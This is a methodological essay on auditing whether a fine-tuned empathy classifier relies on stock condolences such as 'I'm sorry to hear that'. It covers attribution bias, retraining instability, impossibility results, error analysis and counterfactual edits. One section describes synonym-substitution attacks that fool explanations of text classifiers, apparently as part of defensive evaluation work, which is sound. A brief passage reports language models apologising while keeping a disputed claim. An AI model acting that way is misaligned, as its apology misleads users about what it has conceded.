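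Plain gradients had the most position bias in most cases, with a Bias-agg of up to 0.66, yet the gradient norm was best at finding planted tokens in BERT. A method that finds strong cues can evidently still produce a misleading pattern when no such cue is present.

It is hard to say how much of the bias comes from the methods. A model trained on random labels may happen to react more to its first token, in which case highlighting that token is faithful. Some token also has to rank highest even if all the scores are close to zero. Bias-attr is meant to isolate the method's share, because every method explains the same models. The method furthest from the others was also the furthest from an even distribution in all six comparisons for position and in four of six for token type. This suggests that the outlying method adds bias, but it could also be the only method that is right.

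The second experiment used real sentences on topics such as climate change, and the models learned to detect statements of cause and effect almost perfectly. Each text had three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and the researchers tested all six orders. If one sentence contains the strongest evidence, the top highlight should move with it, so each position should have the top highlight a third of the time. BERT's highlights were slightly biased towards the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts. For ModernBERT, the bias was only 0.01 to 0.03 in non-causal texts, but in causal ones it ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for a version of SHAP.

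Position bias is a particular problem with condolences because they usually open a reply. A method that gives the first few tokens inflated scores would seem to show reliance on "I'm sorry to hear that" whether or not the model relied on it. The reordering test can easily be adapted to check for this by moving the phrase to the end of the reply. If the high score stays at the beginning, it probably reflects position.

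### Retrained and untrained models

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of the layers on top of the pre-trained encoder. They used BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each on four datasets, and kept only texts for which both classifiers predicted the same label. For each attribution method, they took each classifier's top 25% of tokens and measured the overlap between the two lists with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of five tokens that share four have a similarity of 4/6, or 0.67. Random lists would average about 0.14.

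They also compared each trained classifier with an "untrained" copy, in which they replaced the weights of the top layers with random ones.

| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

Zafar and colleagues' conclusion that the methods fail the test is too strong. They call the two trained classifiers functionally equivalent and argue that equivalent models should get the same scores, but these pairs only predicted the same label for most of the test texts. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* explains that two networks are functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, and integrated gradients give such networks identical scores. If one classifier relied on "sorry" and the other on "hear",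 as might be the case here, different highlights would be accurate. Zafar and colleagues themselves suggest that redundancy in text may be a cause of the differing scores.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated, as redundant cues are, no ranking can be at once faithful to every model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of features. Suppose that retraining the empathy classifier sometimes produces a model that gives more weight to "sorry" than to "hear", and sometimes the reverse. If a stable ranking puts either word first, it will be wrong about some of these models. It can avoid this only by tying the two words, which makes it incomplete.

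Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging scores across at least 25 retrained models, which gives interchangeable features roughly equal scores. These averages are a good guide to what models tend to learn from a dataset. But a developer deciding whether to release one classifier needs scores for that classifier, and can treat "sorry to hear" as a unit instead of ranking its words.

If redundancy causes the instability, scores should be more stable when only a few words matter. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in speech classifiers (*On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*). They fine-tuned one speech model with nine seeds per task. Average accuracy was at least 99% on every task, but two runs usually shared less than 60% of their highest-scoring inputs. Agreement was much higher when the researchers removed whole words from spoken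 commands, where a few specific words determine the label. For speaker recognition, where the cues are spread over the whole recording, no method was consistently reliable.

Switching to a different type of model changes attributions more than retraining does. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models with identical predictions on 24 datasets and found that their attributions agreed much less between model types, such as tree-based and linear, than within one type. So a developer who audits BERT and then switches to another kind of classifier should repeat the audit.

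The last column of the table looks worse for the methods. Gradient attributions for a trained classifier were as similar to those for its untrained copy as to those for a second trained copy. But the untrained copy kept its encoder, so it still had the information BERT had learned about which words carry meaning. Only KernelSHAP clearly separated the two comparisons, and even it failed for RoBERTa on film reviews.

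Zafar and colleagues also found that in untrained models, every method beat random scores at identifying tokens whose removal changes the label. They count this as another failure, but an untrained model also reacts to some words more than others, and a faithful method should find those words. The result is better evidence that a good score on a deletion test doesn't show that the classifier learned anything sensible, because a classifier with random output weights can also pass.

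### Attacks on explanations

Attribution scores can change a lot when the text barely changes. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that replaces words with synonyms. For each word, it tries up to 15 candidates, rejects those that change the predicted label, and keeps the one that changes the attribution scores most. In one film review, it replaced "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage". The probability of "positive" stayed at 0.99, but the correlation between the old and new integrated gradients scores was below 0.2. The attack worked on all six types of model tested, three of them transformers, and was much more effective than random synonyms.

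Some of its replacements are odd, such as "cine" for "film", and a reader would notice them. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, used a language model to choose words that fit the context. They measure fragility as the largest value an attack can find for

k = (change in attribution scores) / (change in text)

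When the change in text was measured by similarity of meaning, the new attack typically found values 30% to 50% higher than the old one did. In the shortest example, "press the delete key", replacing "press" with "hit" produced scores that had almost no correlation with the original ones (−0.05).

These attacks keep the label the same, but not necessarily the logit. In the "delete key" example, the probability of "negative" fell from 0.99 to 0.95, which for two classes means that the logit fell from about 4.6 to 2.9. The model processed the two sentences differently, so a faithful method should have given them somewhat different scores. The size of the change in scores is still a concern, but not all of that change is error in the attribution method.

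The attacks search for the most damaging synonym, which an honest developer wouldn't do, so they overstate the instability that ordinary rewording would cause. They matter more if someone else has a reason to hide a shortcut. A supplier, for example, could show an auditor only replies whose wording produces harmless-looking highlights. The attacks also matter to an honest developer who draws a conclusion from a single reply, because slightly different wording might have led to a different conclusion. Checking the phrase in many replies with varied wording mostly solves that problem.

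### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The results so far come mostly from experiments on particular models. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit for methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients and Shapley values do. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. (Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem as a proof that the two properties can't coexist, which is a mistake.)

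The theorem is about someone who uses the scores to choose between two hypotheses about how a model behaves near a given input. One hypothesis might be that small changes to a feature have no effect, and the other that they do. There are two main assumptions. First, the baseline must include values outside the range of changes in question. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Then, for any decision rule that uses only the scores,

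specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of accepting the second when it is true. Both are worst-case values across the possible models. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

Three models with a single feature x show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1.

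| Model | Score of x | Effect of a small change near x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, 2x) | 1 | None |
| x | 1 | Output changes |
| 1 | 0 | None |

With only one feature, completeness alone determines the score, which is the output at 1 minus the output at 0. The first two models get the same score despite behaving differently near the input, and the third gets a different score from the first despite behaving identically there. The score depends on what the model does at the baseline, which is irrelevant to the question. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such models exist for any number of features and any score.

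The theorem covers features that can take many values, whereas a phrase is either present or absent, so it does not directly show whether a prediction would change without a given phrase. But the toy classifiers show that the same problem arises for phrases. For a reply with both stock phrases, g and the simpler classifier p + q both have a logit of 2 and give each phrase a Shapley value of 1. Deleting one phrase leaves the logit of g unchanged but lowers that of p + q by 1.

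A score of 0 can also mislead. Suppose that a condolence lowers the logit by 1 when it stands alone, because it sounds perfunctory, and raises it by 1 when a specific clause accompanies it. In a reply with both, the condolence's Shapley value is 0, the average of −1 and +1, and integrated gradients also give 0. Yet deleting the condolence would lower the logit by 1. Completeness guarantees only that the scores add up to the difference between the logits for the whole text and the baseline, not that each score matches the effect of deleting one phrase.

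The theorem concerns the worst case among all possible models, so it doesn't show that the scores for any particular BERT classifier are useless. Integrated gradients with a [MASK] baseline, for example, usually found a single planted token in BERT. Training can produce only a few of the possible models, and someone who knows how a model was trained can rule out many more.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the problem arises in practice by training ten networks on each of eight datasets and trying to predict the effects of changing one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image features were single pixels, which rarely matter individually, so the image results may not carry over to phrases.

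The theorem does not apply in some cases. All common methods recover the behaviour of a linear model, and the gradient reliably predicts the effect of a sufficiently small change. For other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model on changed inputs. In their worst-case example, it takes about 20,000 runs to detect with 90% sensitivity whether any small change to ten pixels affects the output. Testing a known phrase takes far fewer runs, because each reply needs only one run with the phrase and one without it, or 400 runs for 200 replies.

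A newer result shows how narrow the exception for gradients is. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it restricts what the model could predict for other inputs, beyond what the prediction itself already implies. Among all differentiable functions, gradients are not informative in this sense, and neither are Shapley values among decision trees of unlimited depth. Both become informative if the functions are simple enough, for example if there is a limit on how quickly the slope can change. If the slope is d and its rate of change is at most M, then changing the input by h changes the output by an amount between

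d·h − M·h²/2 and d·h + M·h²/2

For d = 1 and h = 1, that is between 0.75 and 1.25 if M is 0.5, but between −4 and 6 if M is 10. These results are for tabular data, but developers rarely know such a limit for a fine-tuned transformer either, so they need other evidence about how the model behaves, such as its predictions on edited texts.

### Different models with identical highlights

A high score can show where the model found its evidence, but not how the model interpreted it. *Signal or noise?*, a study of classifiers for heart recordings, gives the example of a heatmap that highlights the T-wave, a part of the recorded heartbeat. The model may have used the wave's height, its shape or an interval that ends with it. Similarly, a highlight on "I'm sorry to hear that" could come from a model that recognises sincere sympathy or from one that matches the words.

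To test this with the running example, let s be 1 if a reply contains the stock phrase, and let c stand for the specific clause, as in the toy f. Here are two possible classifiers:

r = c + 2sc
m = s + 2c

In r, the phrase counts only if the reply also engages with the person's situation. In m, it adds a point wherever it appears.

| Reply | Logit of r | Logit of m |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry to hear that. Losing your job a week after moving must be frightening." | 3 | 3 |
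| "Losing your job a week after moving must be frightening." | 1 | 2 |
| "I'm sorry to hear that." | 0 | 1 |

On the sincere reply in the first row, integrated gradients and Shapley values assign 1 to the phrase and 2 to the clause for both classifiers, but only m labels the empty condolence empathic. More sincere replies of this kind wouldn't help tell the classifiers apart, because all of them contain both the phrase and the clause.

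The argument doesn't hold for every pattern of highlights, though. Suppose an empty text has a logit of 0, the bare phrase adds nothing, and the clause alone has a positive logit, as in r. The phrase's Shapley value is then half the difference between the logits of the full reply and the clause alone, which is less than half the full logit. The original toy f gives the phrase, scored as one unit, 2 of the 3 points. A classifier that meets these conditions, and so handles the bare phrase correctly, could not produce that score, so these highlights on a sincere reply would be evidence of a shortcut. This result depends on having only two units and a neutral baseline, which real texts seldom offer.

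Leave-one-out distinguishes r from m, but its scores are easy to misread. Deleting the phrase from the sincere reply lowers the logit of r by 2 and that of m by only 1, so the classifier that handles the phrase correctly appears to depend on it more. Deleting the clause is more useful because it leaves the bare condolence. The logit of r then falls to 0 while that of m stays at 1, so the developer can tell the two classifiers apart from their predictions alone, without the highlights.

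## From an impression of the errors to a systematic attribution study

Many claims about shortcuts start with someone reading a classifier's mistakes. An author reads a few dozen misclassified replies, notices "I'm sorry to hear that" in many of them, and writes that the model relies on formulaic language, perhaps with a highlighted example or two. The author may well be right, but the same procedure could easily lead to the same claim about a classifier that ignored the phrase.

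### The trouble with reading only the errors

*Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) surveyed ten papers with error analyses of this kind. Each paper examined between 50 and 200 errors, 85.5 on average, which was often less than 5% of the model's errors. Samples of that size give only rough estimates. If 20 of 50 errors contain a stock phrase, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all errors that contain it is about 28% to 54%, assuming the author picked the 50 at random.

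A bigger sample of errors would still lack a comparison with correct predictions. Suppose annotators labelled 2,000 test replies not empathic, and the classifier wrongly classifies 200 of them as empathic. Someone who read only the errors would get the same impression from both test sets below, because 40% of the errors in each contain a stock phrase.

| Non-empathic replies | Test set A | Test set B |
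|---|---|---|
| Errors with a stock phrase | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| Correct predictions with a stock phrase | 720 of 1,800 | 180 of 1,800 |
| Error rate with a stock phrase | 10% | 31% |
| Error rate without one | 10% | 7% |

In A, the phrase is simply common, and the classifier makes no more mistakes with it than without it. In B, it makes more than four times as many mistakes with the phrase as without it. Even B shows only a correlation, since replies with stock phrases may be harder to classify for some other reason, such as being short. Neither column includes the empathic replies that the classifier labels correctly because of the phrase, so someone who reads only the errors will miss them.

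Vague categories are another problem. Wu and colleagues asked ten people who had worked on question-answering models to reproduce error groups from a published analysis that had sorted 50 of BiDAF's errors by hand. BiDAF is an older model that answers a question by selecting words from a Wikipedia paragraph. The participants used Errudite, an interactive tool that requires precise definitions, such as "longer than 20 tokens" instead of "long". Their definitions of "imprecise answer boundaries" covered from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors. One participant let the answer be off by up to two tokens on each side, while another required a word-overlap score above 0.7. On average, the participants rated their own definitions 4.8 out of 5 for matching the original. "Formulaic language" is at least as open to interpretation. One reader may count only fixed condolences, while another may include every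 "that must be so hard".

Four of the study's ten participants independently suspected that BiDAF identifies the type of answer a question needs but chooses the wrong candidate of that type. For instance, when asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, it picks John Debney, who arranged the theme in 1996, instead of Murray Gold. Wu and colleagues found 192 errors of this kind, or 5.7% of the total. But BiDAF got 79% of questions exactly right when the paragraph contained such a distractor, compared with 80% for all questions whose answer was an entity such as a person or a date. Among predictions of the right type, 88% were exactly right. Participants who had believed the hypothesis dropped or revised it after making comparisons like these.

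The figures are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they look. The 80% includes the questions with distractors. If those were nine tenths of the total, accuracy would be 89% without a distractor and 79% with one. The 88% is bound to be higher than the 79% because it leaves out only predictions of the wrong type, which are all errors. Testing the hypothesis requires comparing accuracy on questions with and without distractors.

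Wu and colleagues then replaced the wrongly chosen answer with a meaningless "#" in all 192 paragraphs. BiDAF switched to the correct answer in 91 cases, switched to another wrong answer in 56, and selected the "#" in 45. So removing the distractor corrected about half of the errors that looked like distraction, or 2.7% of all errors. The 5.7% of errors that fit the description is therefore an overestimate of the share the distractor caused.

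### How people misread highlights

Someone who reads attribution scores off coloured text is still relying on an impression, even though the scores are numbers.

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences from reviews, with the words coloured at random, and asked them to rate how important a particular word had been to the model on a scale from 1 to 7. Ideally, the ratings would depend only on the colour. Colour had by far the largest effect, but workers also gave higher ratings to longer words (up to about eight letters), words in short sentences, words with strong sentiment, and words they saw later in the session. One worker could not see why a full stop would matter and rated it 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color".

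The effect of word length appeared again in a German study with 25 people and in an English study with 60 people that used real integrated gradients scores. The effect of sentiment did not reappear with those scores, so it is less certain. If the sentiment effect is real, a reader of "I'm sorry to hear that" would overrate "sorry" and underrate "to" even if both had the same colour.

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a word's colour changes how important its neighbour seems, as with "New" and "York". In the study, 100 crowd workers rated the importance of words in Wikipedia sentences, some coloured by random scores and some by SHAP scores. With random scores, workers rated a moderately coloured word closer to the colour of its left-hand neighbour when the two belonged to the same phrase. Unrelated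 neighbours had the opposite effect, so a word seemed less important next to a brighter one. With SHAP scores, the effect within phrases came from the right-hand neighbour and could go in either direction.

It is therefore fairly clear that neighbouring words matter, but much less clear how. Some of the individual results were only just significant (p = 0.038 and 0.049), and the word's own colour had a much larger effect. Still, two methods that give a condolence the same total credit may leave readers with different impressions if they divide it differently among the words.

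Better displays help only partly. In the experiments by Schuff and colleagues, bar charts removed the effect of word length and a colour correction removed the drift over the session, but most of the other distortions remained. For a study of a whole classifier, it is safer to calculate the result from the attribution scores and use highlighted texts only as illustrations.

### Combining scores over a corpus

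The rule for combining scores from many texts affects which cues rank highest. Suppose "sorry" scores 0.1 in each of 400 replies and "bereavement" scores 0.4 in each of five. "Sorry" ranks higher by total score, with 40 against 2, but "bereavement" ranks higher by average score. Totals favour common words, including ones like "the", and averages favour rare words.

Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023), in *Class Explanations*, chose a kind of average. They studied a BERT classifier that decides which of Sweden's two main parties a parliamentary speech came from. They ran LIME on 2,000 speeches, kept the ten highest-scoring words of each correctly classified one, and ranked each word j by

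h_j = (1/m_j) · Σ_i W_ij

where W_ij is the word's LIME score in speech i and m_j is the number of times it occurs in the collection. This put terms like "benefits dependency" at the top and words like "as" and "one" at the bottom. An alternative ranking used word embeddings to separate political vocabulary from general vocabulary. The method then prints the top words with the text around them, so that a reader can see how speakers used them.

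The classifier correctly classified 88% of the 211 speeches whose explanations leaned towards political vocabulary, and 79% of the other 1,789. The gap is too large to be chance, but speeches full of political vocabulary may simply be easier to classify. Both rankings have a serious drawback for an audit of stock phrases, because they push common words down the list and stock phrases consist mostly of common words.

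Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, added a stability check. Their classifier sorts web texts into eight types, such as how-to guides and interactive discussions. They trained it 100 times, each time on a random two-thirds of 38,760 texts, and calculated integrated gradients for the correctly classified held-out texts. From each text they took the 20 highest-scoring words, and they kept a word as a keyword for a class only if it appeared in more than 60% of the runs. The keywords mostly look sensible. For interactive discussion, the top ones were "question", "faq", "forum" and "answer".

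Rönnqvist and colleagues describe the filter as a way to remove spurious keywords, but it only removes unstable ones. A shortcut in the dataset will be present in nearly every random split, so it will pass the filter. The top keyword for opinion texts was "psalms", selected in 94% of the runs, probably because the collection contains many religious blogs. They also applied the method only to correct predictions. They note that one could apply it to errors instead, and comparing the two lists would be more useful than either alone.

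Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, went further and tried to separate shortcuts from legitimate cues automatically. Their method has three steps:

- Average each token's attention weight over a corpus, with a penalty for rare tokens, to find the tokens that seem important.
- Compare two datasets for the same task, and keep tokens that are important in only one of them. "Spielberg" may matter in film reviews, but it won't in restaurant reviews.
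- Replace each remaining token with synonyms, and keep it only if accuracy changes noticeably.

Crowd workers then judged whether each of the top 50 tokens determined the sentiment of sample sentences. If it did not, the researchers counted it as a true shortcut. From the first step to the last, the share of true shortcuts rose from 2% to 32% for SST2, from 18% to 56% for Yelp reviews and from 78% to 100% for Amazon kitchen reviews. Using integrated gradients instead of attention gave similar final figures (34% for SST2 and 60% for Yelp), which suggests that the results depend mostly on the later steps.

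The 100% is less impressive than it sounds. The workers were surely right that words on the kitchen list, such as "utensils" and "Cuisinart", do not determine sentiment, but their judgments don't show whether the model relies on those words. When Wang and colleagues masked the listed words in kitchen reviews that contained them, accuracy went from 99.15% to 99.21%. A better test used biographies of surgeons and physicians, in which earlier researchers had deliberately made gender predict the occupation. Six of the method's top ten tokens were gendered words such as "she" and "mrs.", and its top 50 included nine of the twelve gendered words on the earlier researchers' list.

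The comparison between datasets would probably fail to flag stock condolences. "I'm sorry to hear that" is common wherever people offer support, so it could be important in two empathy datasets and be mistaken for a legitimate cue in both.

One can also look for phrases behind the errors without attribution scores. The PREMISE algorithm, which Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2023) summarise in *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns*, uses only the texts and a record of which predictions were wrong to search for combinations of tokens that distinguish errors from correct predictions. To avoid listing thousands of combinations, it looks for the set of patterns that compresses the data best, so each pattern must save more space than it takes up. For a model that answers questions about images, it found "how" with "many" (counting questions)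 and "what" with "color", "colors" or "colour".

Because PREMISE also uses the correct predictions, it can detect shortcuts that lead to correct answers. For example, the model correctly answered hard questions containing "who", "took" and a word like "photo" because the answer in that dataset was nearly always "photographer". Such word combinations suit stock phrases better than single-word lists do. But they ignore word order, so "sorry" with "hear" would match both the condolence and "Sorry, I don't want to hear about it". They are also only correlations with errors, like the 31% and 7% in test set B.

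If the researcher already has a cue in mind, a simple corpus measure is the cue's average share of the total attribution. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, used it to follow a planted shortcut during training. He put a token that gave away the label in front of 80% of the training texts, trained two small transformers for five epochs with three random seeds, and calculated

M = average over texts of (Σ |score of cue tokens| / Σ |score of all tokens|)

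after each epoch. The share peaked at around the third epoch. Dhayalkar stresses that validation accuracy remained high, so accuracy alone would not reveal the shortcut. It did suffer, though. DistilBERT's best accuracy on one task was 84.6% with the planted tokens and 88.9% without them. The scores came from gradient times input at the embedding layer, which may be little more than rounding error in models of the BERT family. The measure itself works with any method, but it needs a correction for length, because a five-token phrase in a ten-token reply would get half the total even if every token scored the same.

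### Three applied studies

Applied studies usually combine these tools with a good deal of reading. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained RoBERTa on 20,000 online news comments from the Civil Comments dataset and examined its errors with SHAP and integrated gradients. The model was 94% accurate on 4,000 test comments, but always answering "non-toxic" would have been 92% accurate. For toxic comments, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was only 0.62, with 118 false positives and 120 false negatives.

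SHAP concentrated its scores on a few words, while integrated gradients spread them over many. In false positives, SHAP sometimes highlighted a single charged word, and Dhara and Sheth conclude that the model relies too much on such trigger words. They showed only that the two methods produce different-looking explanations for a handful of comments they selected. They did not remove the trigger words or check how SHAP scores the same words in comments the model correctly classified as non-toxic. Their example of a false positive is a sarcastic remark about Hillary Clinton looking down on the "deplorable masses", which some readers would call toxic, so the label may be wrong. There were only 238 errors, so they could have scored all of them, plus an equal number of correct predictions with similar vocabulary.

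Aghababaei and colleagues used a much larger sample for their agency classifier, consisting of 802 short texts written to mobilise people for a cause. The writers and 2,347 other people had highlighted the passages they found most effective. The highlighted words contained at least 40% of the maximum agency score possible for the same number of words. Short highlights contained about two and a half times as much of the score as random words.

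The scores overlap with human choices more than chance would explain, and the researchers take this as proof that integrated gradients capture agency correctly. But the people were choosing persuasive rather than agentic passages, and overlap with human choices is a test of plausibility, not faithfulness. The researchers had also removed everything that contradicted the overall prediction from the scores before comparing them.

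In a second study, they trained a classifier on just 336 stories about verbal aggression until it classified them all correctly, then listed the highest-scoring words for each class. They overfitted it deliberately to bring out whatever distinguishes the classes in that collection. This could be an easy way to find candidate cues in training data, but it cannot show what a normally trained classifier relies on, because the overfitted model will also have memorised coincidental patterns.

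In *Explainable Collaborative Problem Solving Diagnosis with BERT using SHAP*, Wong, Bulathwela and Cukurova (2025) found that a BERT model recognised one class fairly well for no apparent reason. The model sorts what students say during group work into ten classes. For each class, they averaged each word's SHAP scores over the test utterances and listed the 20 words with the largest averages. The list for "building shared understanding" (F1 of 0.62) contained words like "radius" and "diagram", which fit the geometry task. "Regulating scripting", which means organising how the group follows its instructions, had the same F1, but 18 of its 20 words counted against the class, and the other two were "02" and "ten".

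Wong and colleagues conclude that good performance does not guarantee a reasonable explanation. The evidence for this class could also consist of many ordinary words with small scores, which a top-20 list would miss. Wong and colleagues also found that "alcohol" counted towards three problem-solving classes, apparently because students calculating the width of a road had started talking about drunk driving. They call the word spurious, and it probably is, but nobody tested the effect of removing it. The model also never predicted two of the three classes in the test data, so "alcohol" cannot have caused it to assign either of those labels wrongly there.

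### A study design for the empathy classifier

Suppose the developer of the empathy classifier has read some of its errors and suspects that it relies on stock condolences. The design below could support or undermine that suspicion. Its numbers are only examples.

The developer lists 20 stock phrases before computing any scores. The phrases should come from the training data, for instance from recurring phrases of three to six words that are more common in empathic replies. The list needs precise rules for what counts as a match, such as whether "so sorry to hear this" counts as "sorry to hear that". The developer sets aside the replies that prompted the suspicion, because they can't also confirm it. A search tool like PREMISE can suggest more phrases, as long as it runs on these replies.

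The study then matches each stock phrase with a control phrase of similar length, frequency, usual position and emotional tone that is about equally common in empathic and non-empathic replies. A good control for "I'm sorry to hear that" might be "I'm sorry for replying late". Both start with "I'm sorry" and often open a reply, so an attribution method that favours openings or emotional words should favour both. A model that reacts to "sorry" alone would also treat them alike, so a control phrase used to test for that should not contain the word.

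To measure the error rates, the developer needs labels that do not depend on the phrases. Two annotators can judge whether each reply engages with the person's situation while the software hides any stock phrase from them. The developer then calculates the error rates from this section's first table for both stock and control phrases. Attribution scores don't require labels, so the attribution part of the study can use many more replies, say 50 for each of the 40 phrases.

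Comparing the scores of stock phrases in false positives with those in correctly rejected replies can be misleading. False positives have higher logits by definition, so with any method whose scores add up to the logit, something in them has to score higher. Comparing stock phrases with control phrases within each group mostly avoids this problem.

The developer should use at least two attribution methods that work differently. For a BERT classifier, the L2 norm of the gradient is a reasonable choice because it was good at finding planted tokens, although it has no sign to show whether a token raises or lowers the classifier's score. Shapley values have a sign, and treating the whole phrase as one unit avoids splitting the credit among its words. Before applying either method, the developer can check that it finds a planted two-word cue. To adjust the gradient score for length, the developer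 can divide the phrase's average score per token by the average for the whole reply, so that 1 means the phrase is average for the reply.

The developer has to finalize all settings before computing the real scores. Sarpong and Commey list five choices that define an attribution method: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference input, the path from the reference to the text, the distribution of altered texts, and the rule for passing credit through the network. Some of these apply only to certain methods. The report should also state how the developer combined token scores into phrase scores.

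The developer also trains five control models of the same design on data in which the stock phrases are equally common under both labels, since a phrase can score highly in a model that has no reason to rely on it. For phrase pair k, the quantity of interest is

d_k = (S_k − C_k) − (S′_k − C′_k)

where S_k and C_k are the average scores of the stock phrase and its control phrase in the classifier under study, and S′_k and C′_k are the same averages over the five control models. The results might look like this.

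| Average gradient score | Classifier under study | Control models |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrases | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Control phrases | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Difference | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The average d_k is 0.5. Without the control models, the developer would have reported a difference of 1.1, more than half of which also appears in models with no reason to rely on the phrases.

The statistical test should treat the phrase pair as the unit, not the reply. Fifty replies with "I'm sorry to hear that" are repeated measurements of one phrase, and counting them as independent would exaggerate the evidence. A sign-flip test suits this design because, if the suspicion is wrong, each d_k is as likely to be negative as positive. The developer flips the signs in all 2^20 possible ways, and the p-value is the proportion that give an average at least as far from 0 as the observed one. With five pairs, the p-value cannot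 be below 2/32, about 0.06, so a two-sided test at the 5% level needs at least six pairs. If the conclusion requires a significant result from both attribution methods, each can be tested at the 5% level without a correction for multiple tests.

The classifier might also differ from the control models because of chance variation between training runs. To check this, the developer can treat each control model in turn as the classifier under study and compare it with the other four. If these five placebo comparisons also produce averages of around 0.5, the original result is weak evidence of anything beyond chance.

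A non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small, so it is not evidence that the classifier ignores the phrases. The developer should decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, perhaps 0.2. A confidence interval entirely below 0.2 would be evidence against the suspicion, while one from −0.3 to 0.9 would be inconclusive. If the result supports the suspicion, the developer still has to confirm it by editing the phrases out of real replies, and can use the values of d_k to choose which phrases to edit first.

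## Testing a suspected phrase by editing the text

A counterfactual edit tests reliance directly because it changes the suspected phrase while keeping the concept the same. A developer can delete "I'm sorry to hear that" from a reply, check that the reply is still as empathic, and run the classifier on both versions. The difference between the two outputs is the effect of the phrase in that reply. The developer doesn't have to choose a baseline or divide the effect among the phrase's five words. Unlike masking, the edit also produces a text that someone could have written.

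An attribution score at best predicts how editing a phrase will change the classifier's output. The same edit can affect two classifiers differently even when their attribution highlights are identical. The hard part of editing is changing the phrase while keeping the concept the same.

### A two-by-two test

Deleting the phrase from sincere replies shows whether it raises the classifier's score when real engagement is present, but not whether it can produce a high score without engagement. A full test needs replies with and without engagement, each with and without the phrase. Suppose someone writes that they lost their job a week after moving. The table gives invented probabilities of the label "empathic" for replies to this message, from a model that tracks the concept and from one that tracks the phrase.

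| Reply | Engages | Phrase | Concept model | Phrase model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry to hear that. Losing your job a week after moving must be frightening." | Yes | Yes | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| "Losing your job a week after moving must be frightening." | Yes | No | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| "I'm sorry to hear that. Anyway, are you free on Saturday?" | No | Yes | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| "Anyway, are you free on Saturday?" | No | No | 0.06 | 0.10 |

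In the concept model, the phrase adds 0.02 whether or not the reply engages, and engagement adds 0.87. In the phrase model, the phrase adds 0.62 to the engaged reply and 0.80 to the unengaged one, while engagement adds only 0.07 with the phrase and 0.25 without it. Both models classify the first and last replies correctly. If 95% of a test set consists of replies like those two, the phrase model will be about 95% accurate, and its accuracy won't show that it relies on the phrase.

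Reporting the two effects of the phrase separately is better than averaging them. The earlier classifier r relies on the phrase, but only when it appears alongside a specific clause, so r doesn't misclassify an empty condolence.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, explain when removing a cue is enough to test for a shortcut. They define a cue's necessity as how likely the correct label is to change when the cue is replaced, and its sufficiency as how likely adding the cue is to produce the label in a text that lacks both. A director's name in a film review is neither necessary nor sufficient, so a good model should ignore it, and swapping the name is a fair test. The word "not" is often necessary without being sufficient. Even a perfect model changes its answer when "not" is removed, so testing for a shortcut requires texts that contain the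 word but have different labels.

If only engagement counts as empathy, a stock condolence, like the director's name, should not affect the classifier's score. If annotators treat a condolence as weak empathy, a small drop in the score after deleting it may be correct, and the third reply in the table may deserve a weak positive label. In that case, the developer needs replies that contain the phrase but express no sympathy.

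### Finding replies with the phrase but no empathy

Real text often contains apologetic wording without the act it suggests. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined how language models respond when a user disputes a claim they made. Of the replies that apologised, 58.7% still maintained the original claim, not far below the 68.1% of replies without an apology. People can also tell rote apologies from more considered ones, at least when the apology is for a chatbot's error. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), participants liked rote apologies less than empathic or explanatory ones.

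For a particular phrase, the developer will probably have to write some of the replies:

- Quoted: "My old boss wrote 'I'm sorry to hear that' on every card."
- Sarcastic: "A whole week of unpacking? I'm so sorry to hear that."
- Dismissive: "I'm sorry to hear that, but people lose jobs every day."

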